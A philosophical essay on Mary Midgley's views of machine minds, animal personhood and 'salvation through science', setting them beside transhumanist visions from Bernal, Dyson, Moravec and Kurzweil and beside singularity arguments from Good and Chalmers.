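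These results refute the claim that computers cannot produce anything new, surprising and valuable. They also refute the common reply that a computer only gives back what people have put into it, unless "put into it" includes everything that follows from what people have written, in which case human mathematicians are in much the same position. Boden was right, and she was cautious about how far the machines would go. But success is easier to recognize in mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not, so the model did not need much taste. The results are weaker evidence about poetry or philosophy, where people disagree about what counts as success.

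Midgley never denied that machines could solve hard problems, so the results don't refute her main position, but they do challenge *Zombies Can't Concentrate*. There she says that work such as writing an article needs constant direction, which can come only from the person's attentive mind, and also that machines can solve problems without any subjectivity. Both claims seemed safe when she wrote, because machines then solved mostly narrow problems. But a long mathematical proof needs direction as much as an article does, since each stage requires a choice of what to try next and what to abandon. If the OpenAI model has no experience, as she would surely have said, then people direct such work through conscious attention, but it can also be directed without it. She could accept this and keep her point about pianists and drivers, but she would have to give up any suggestion that work of this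 quality is evidence of a conscious mind.

Neither result settles anything about motive or feeling. Erdős wanted to know the answer, and other mathematicians spent years on the question because they found it beautiful or hoped to be the one who solved it. A model can have a goal in the functional sense that it keeps working towards a proof and changes course when an approach fails. Boden would reasonably count that as a kind of purpose. But a model could do all this without caring at all about the outcome, and the proof would be just as good.

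### The dolphins in Hawaii

Midgley had explained in an essay about animals, long before these results, why that kind of indifference matters. The essay first appeared in 1985 as *Persons and Non-Persons* and became *Is a Dolphin a Person?* (1996) in the collection. In May 1977 two men released two bottle-nosed dolphins from the University of Hawaii's Institute of Marine Biology. One of the men, Kenneth le Vasseur, had helped look after the dolphins and believed the conditions were endangering their lives. His lawyer told the court that the laboratory had overworked the dolphins, cut their food, isolated them from each other and taken away their toys. One dolphin, Puka, had begun to harm herself and then become lethargic.

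Le Vasseur's defence was that he had chosen the lesser of two evils, which the law allowed if he had acted to prevent a more serious harm to himself or to "another". The judge ruled that "another" meant another person, and that dolphins were property. He would not discuss how intelligent an animal had to be to count as a person, because he thought "person" simply meant a human being. The defence then argued that the "other" was the United States, whose values the laboratory had injured. Nobody in court seems to have objected to treating a country as "another", and the judge rejected the argument only because theft was a more serious offence than cruelty to animals.

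Midgley points out that "person" never simply meant "human being". The Latin *persona* was an actor's mask, then a character in a play. Christians speak of three persons in God, and lawyers treat cities and colleges as persons that can sue. But Roman law did not count slaves as persons, and in 1931 a Massachusetts court decided that a law about "every person qualified to vote" did not let women serve on juries. She concludes that asking who is a person is more like asking who is important than who has two legs. The answer depends on which drama people think is going on, and those who already have parts in it tend to find new characters absurd.

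The most influential modern answer is Kant's, that a person is a rational being who can choose, and whom others must never treat merely as a means. Kant contrasted persons with things, which was a powerful way to condemn slavery but left no category in between. Midgley remarks that "a mouse is not a thing either". Kant did condemn cruelty to animals, though mainly because it might make people cruel to each other. She replies that, by this reasoning, a man who kept his temper with his family by beating his dog would have done nothing wrong.

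Midgley thinks rationality is the wrong measure of what animals are owed. Using it would require people to decide how much rationality was enough. In her view, what entitles a creature to basic consideration is "not intellectual capacity, but emotional fellowship", and some animals have claims closer to those of humans because they can form deep and lasting relationships. Dolphins and apes have this ability, and their skill with the symbols that researchers teach them is at most a sign of it. One difficulty with her view is that a solitary animal may form no friendships and still feel pain. It helps that she also agrees with Bentham that the question is whether animals can suffer.

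Midgley uses the example of a computer to test whether intelligence creates a moral claim. A machine that can do calculations beyond any human being has no such claim, she says, and more intelligence would not give it one. She makes an exception only for a machine that "seemed to be conscious, sensitive and endowed with emotions". By that standard, the OpenAI model deserves no consideration for its unit distance proof, while a dolphin would deserve a good deal even if it could not count to ten. Midgley does not reserve moral consideration for humans, so a machine that could suffer would deserve it too, but she warns that the people who built one would face Frankenstein's problem.

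It would be hard to tell, though, whether a machine that seemed to have feelings really had them. In the later zombie article, Midgley explains that people recognise feeling in others through delicate powers of expression and long experience of similar creatures. A dolphin that stops eating and harms itself resembles many other animals in distress, but there would be no similar creatures to compare with a manufactured mind. She doubts that its makers could ever tell whether they had succeeded. Language models make this even harder, because they learn from what people have written and can describe grief fluently whether or not they feel any.

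## Computers as a route to salvation, and the later dispute over AI

Midgley uses the phrase "salvation through science" for the hope that science will supply the meaning, rescue or immortality that people once sought in religion. She examined this hope in her Gifford Lectures, published as *Science as Salvation* (1992). The idea is ancient, she writes, and "by no means nonsense". Seventeenth-century scientists took it for granted because they believed that God had made nature and that studying it was one way of praising him, which they saw as the purpose of human life. Later scientists mostly left God out, but many still expected their work to give life a meaning.

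Midgley was not attacking science itself. Gustafson (1993), in *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*, warned religious readers hoping for such an attack that her book would disappoint them. Midgley was a humanist who did not believe in God, and she thought that if people have only this life, relieving their misery now is all the more urgent.

### The moral authority of science

In *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, an article from the same year as the book, Midgley asks what people could mean when they say that they live in a scientific age and so do not need religion. She points out that most people know very little science, and that although scientists do a great deal of research, musicians also make a great deal of music and nobody speaks of a musical age. She concludes that the authority of science is mainly moral. People associate scientists with honesty, modesty and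 a refusal to comfort themselves with daydreams, and they trust an outlook that seems to have these virtues.

Midgley admires the virtues but points out that they are all forms of restraint, and that thrift is useful only to someone who knows what they are saving for. She thinks many twentieth-century scientists, encouraged by Popper, narrowed "science" to particular results they could establish by standard methods. But people still wanted a larger picture, and scientists went on supplying one in the opening and closing chapters of popular books. When she complained about these chapters, some scientists told her that everyone knew not to take them seriously.

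Her main example is the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who in 1978 proposed to divert the power of religion to the service of science. Wilson quoted the questions that God asks Job, such as whether he has been down to the springs of the sea, and replied that scientists now know the answers. Midgley finds three things mixed together in this myth. The first is wonder at the natural world, which she calls a real part of "our salvation". The second is an absurdly high estimate of how much Wilson's own science, or any science, contributes to understanding that world. The third is a groundless hope, and Wilson himself wrote of "blind hopes", that human life on earth will go on expanding and improving for ever.

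The wonder and the hope should be kept separate because the wonder makes the hope more persuasive. A reader who has just admired a photograph of a galaxy may be more willing to believe a prediction about human destiny, although the photograph is no evidence for it. Bleak pictures of the universe can be equally dramatic. The biochemist Jacques Monod wrote that human beings exist because their number came up at Monte Carlo, meaning that the universe has no purpose. According to Gustafson, Midgley replied that this insults casinos, which people deliberately design to produce winners.

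### Stars, dust and the Omega Point

Her examples of groundless hope become stranger as they approach the present. The earliest comes from J. D. Bernal, a physicist and Marxist who predicted in 1929 that humans would colonise most of the stars. The editorial *Pork Pie in the Sky* (1992), on Midgley's book, quotes him as saying that the stars "cannot be allowed to continue in their own way". He thought people would turn them into efficient heat engines to make the universe last millions of millions of times longer. Bernal also expected scientists to become the government, and eventually a new species that would leave the rest of humanity behind.

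Freeman Dyson, another physicist, asked in 1979 whether life could last for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He supposed that a very simple material, such as a cloud of dust, could support the same thoughts as a human brain, but more slowly as it cooled. On his assumptions, a creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. If it cools at the right rate, its thoughts can add up without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, while the energy it uses stays finite, like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never reaches 2. It would also have to hibernate for longer and longer periods to get rid of waste heat. Midgley describes these descendants as computer programs, and imagines them waking up now and then to do some mathematics and talk quietly about it.

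The Omega Point, the last of these visions, comes from *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) by the astronomer John Barrow and the physicist Frank Tipler. They argued that intelligent life, once it exists, will never die out. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, self-copying robots would spread through space until computer life filled the universe, which by then would have stopped expanding and begun to collapse. At the Omega Point, life would control all matter in every possible universe and have stored infinite information. Barrow and Tipler add in a footnote that a theologian might call such life omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

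Midgley objects that Barrow and Tipler never explain why storing all this information would be good. Aristotle pointed out that people store things in order to use them, so storage cannot be the aim of anything, "let alone everything". Barrow and Tipler could answer that the programs would use what they stored, but then the value would lie in what the programs do, which the passage she quotes does not describe. She suspects that the real purpose is to avoid death, since writers of this kind hold that life means nothing now unless the human species will go on for ever. This condition is strange, because a man nursing a sick child can see the point of doing so without knowing what will happen in a trillion years.

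Midgley picks out two beliefs behind these schemes and calls both superstitions. One is that people are really the same as computer programs, which would make an escape from the body possible. The other is that future progress is certain, which would guarantee that the escape will happen. She thinks readers don't notice the superstition because they don't expect it from scientists.

Midgley is a little unfair to Dyson. Gustafson points out that Dyson openly gave up any claim to being "scientifically respectable" when he wrote about the distant future, and said that he was mixing science with science fiction. Some of these speculations were also easier to test than Midgley allowed. According to David Midgley, she held that nobody could conceivably test Barrow and Tipler's by observation. But in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, the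 universe will not collapse as Barrow and Tipler expected, and Dyson's creatures will not be able to go on cooling for ever. Midgley's objection about storage applies whether or not the universe collapses.

### Predictions and ideals

Midgley (1987), in *Evolution as a Religion*, traces the belief in certain progress to a mistaken picture of evolution. Lamarck and Herbert Spencer imagined an escalator rising from lifeless matter to humanity and then to something higher. Darwin's theory describes something more like a branching bush, in which species adapt to their surroundings, and some stay the same or become simpler. Darwin saw no "innate tendency to progressive development". But the molecular biologist William Day ended an otherwise sober book in 1979 by predicting an "Omega man", far more intelligent than present humans, who might arrive in under 10,000 years. Natural selection is too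 slow for that, so Day concluded that people would have to make him.

Midgley asks what kind of superhuman people should make. Human ideals vary so much that a committee might have to choose among a super-Einstein, a super-Buddha and a super-Napoleon, and it would build its own faults into whichever it chose. Aiming for "more intelligence" does not settle the choice, because clever people can be as weak and wicked as stupid ones. When people praise someone's intelligence, she says, they usually mean imagination, good sense and decent aims as well as cleverness. She also worries that people will put off dealing with famine or the arms race because they expect the superhumans to do it.

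Her general complaint is that such prophets confuse predictions, which rest on evidence, with ideals, which need reasons for thinking them good. Someone who mixes the two can treat the claim that a future is coming as a reason to think it good, and also treat its supposed goodness as a reason to expect it.

Midgley accepts that inventors need faith. The railway engineers George and Robert Stephenson had faith in the locomotive, but they tested their work at every step, and their backers could see what they were doing. She calls this "open-eyed faith" and contrasts it with blind faith, which nobody can justify in this way.

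"Visions, Secular, Sacred and Scientific" continued this line of thought in the 1996 collection. Kidd lists the 1994 and 1995 versions as "Visions, Secular and Sacred", so "Scientific" was new in the book. The change suits the argument of the Gifford Lectures that scientists, much like religious people, have visions and need to examine them just as carefully.

Midgley returned to the subject at the end of her life. The third part of *What Is Philosophy For?* (2018) is titled "Mindlessness and Machine Worship", and the fourth opens with chapters called "What Kind of Singularity?" and "Can Intelligence be Measured?". Williams, in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes the inventor's definition of the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid that it will transform human life irreversibly. Forecasters usually expect it to come when machines overtake people in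 intelligence. But machines could overtake people only if intelligence developed along a single line, and Midgley had argued since the 1980s that it does not.

### Moving out of the brain

While Midgley was studying physicists, the roboticist Hans Moravec was working out how a person might become a program. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain, starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second. He estimated that the whole brain does 10,000 times as much work. Computing power had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty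 years and a personal computer in forty.

Moravec then describes an operation. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that does the same work. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, notices no difference, and lets the surgeon remove the tissue. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in a new body. Widely scattered copies of the program would make permanent death very unlikely. Moravec's story ends with a civilisation that spreads outwards from the sun and turns lifeless matter into mind, an ending much like the Omega Point.

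Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, reviewed Moravec's ideas in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, two years before *Science as Salvation* appeared. He does not mention Midgley but makes two of her complaints, that Moravec fails to separate established science from speculation and that he presents a supposedly inevitable future as a desirable one. Penrose also doubts that the button would reveal a loss of awareness. A patient might not notice losing a small piece of brain, and might notice later losses even less because there would be less of the patient left to notice them. The patient's awareness could therefore fade away even though every test went well.

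Moravec's own account raises another difficulty. He expects transferred minds to swap memories and skills until each consists mostly of other people's experiences, and says that life, death and identity will then lose their present meaning. Anyone who has the operation in order to survive might reasonably doubt that the resulting mind would still be theirs. Moravec would also transfer dolphins, because their brains contain hard-won information. Copying them into a data bank does not seem to show the respect Midgley wanted for dolphins as fellow creatures with friendships of their own.

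Kurzweil made such ideas popular. According to The Christian Century, he believes it will soon be possible to digitise all the information that makes up a person. The magazine also quotes a comment on preserving brains after death: "I want to live forever. If that means existing as software, so be it!"

Robert Geraci, who teaches religious studies, calls the movement "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise what it shares with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Believers divide the world into mind and machine on one side and body and biology on the other. They feel trapped by slow learning and by death, look forward to a glorious new world of computation, and expect to enter it in new bodies. Some expect a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life, just as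 Christ reigns for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem in the Book of Revelation.

Geraci and Robinson do not list Midgley among their sources, and Geraci worked from the religious texts themselves. He is less hostile than she is. He thinks people who promise immortal minds are doing religious work and competing with other religions, which does not by itself make them wrong. Tirosh-Samuelson, in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, takes a similar view of the wider movement to improve human beings through technology. By contrast, a summary on the Gifford Lectures website applies Midgley's argument directly and suggests that admirers of Elon Musk have moved their hope of salvation from science to technology.

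Recent critics write more about money and power. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build machines with general intelligence grew out of a group of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, with roots in eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym of the ideologies' names. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems that have well-defined tasks and that engineers can test. Midgley had connected the superhuman project with eugenics in 1987, and had seen Bernal's ruling scientists as a group who wanted to run the world without interference from voters. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as a physicist, attacks billionaires' plans for space empires and endless life. He also stresses the physical obstacles to living on Mars, much as Midgley did when Dyson offered to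 adapt people for outdoor life there. She said that a biologist who proposed winged pigs would first have to deal with the skeleton. In *Technological Salvation?*, tedp discusses Becker, a pastor and Pope Leo XIV as critics who might rescue people from idolatry.

### Can a religious pattern be true?

A forecast may resemble a religious prophecy and still come true. A doctor who tells a patient that he will live if he changes his ways sounds rather like a preacher, but may be right. Midgley would agree, since she insists that calling something a myth does not mean calling it false. The resemblance is a reason to examine the evidence carefully, especially when people badly want the conclusion to be true, but it is not a substitute for doing so.

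The forecast also has sources that were not very religious. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good. Turing warned in 1951 that if machines came to think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He was anxious about this and did not promise salvation. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one.

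David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's idea into an argument with stated premises. The premises are that people will before long build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that this machine will soon lead to a more intelligent one, and that the second machine will soon lead to one as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A critic may reject a premise, for example by arguing that each improvement will be harder than the last, but calling the argument a religion does not show which premise is false.

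Chalmers also has an answer to Midgley's point that intelligence is not one thing. His argument needs only some ability, such as skill in designing AI systems, that machines can use to produce successors with more of it, provided that other important abilities tend to increase along with it. But good sense and decent aims, the parts of intelligence that Midgley thought superhuman projects left out, might not increase with design skill.

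The evidence has changed considerably since 1996. AI systems now write complicated software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Moravec's estimate of hardware was cautious, since supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations a second in the early 2000s. He was less successful with software, because he thought artificial neural networks were best at simple learning of the kind that slugs do, and today's leading systems are neural networks. A commentator for New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) dismissed the singularity partly because nobody had yet made a machine as intelligent as an amoeba, an argument that critics can no longer rely on.

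Forecasters of very capable machines can now show their backers working systems, roughly as the Stephensons showed theirs a working engine. Midgley's complaint about blind faith therefore has much less force against them than it had in 1987. It still applies to people who expect to live for ever as software, because nobody has moved a human mind, or any part of one, into a computer. It also applies to anyone who assumes that very capable machines will make people's lives good. Some writers avoid both mistakes. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, for instance, sets out to investigate a range of scenarios without predicting which will happen.

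### Is it inevitable?

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote in 1981 that people could expect "major efforts to improve the nature of man himself" within 10,000 years, provided among other things that "anti-science fanatics" did not take over. Midgley notes that such writers first say that superhumans are coming and then urge people not to miss the chance. She compares this with Marxist writings and with Matthew's Gospel, where people do things so that a prophecy may be fulfilled, and finds "a duty to produce the inevitable" unsatisfactory. Nobody needs to work for something that will happen anyway, and people can refuse to work for it if it depends on them.

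Penrose finds a similar step in Moravec, who suggests that if people cannot beat the computers, they may as well join them. This assumes that people will keep building the computers. Chalmers is more careful. He argues for what will happen unless a "defeater" prevents it, and he counts deliberate prevention as one of the defeaters, so people can still ask whether they should prevent it.

A company that builds AI may still say that it cannot stop alone, because its competitors would carry on. That may well be true, but an agreement between the companies could change what those competitors do.
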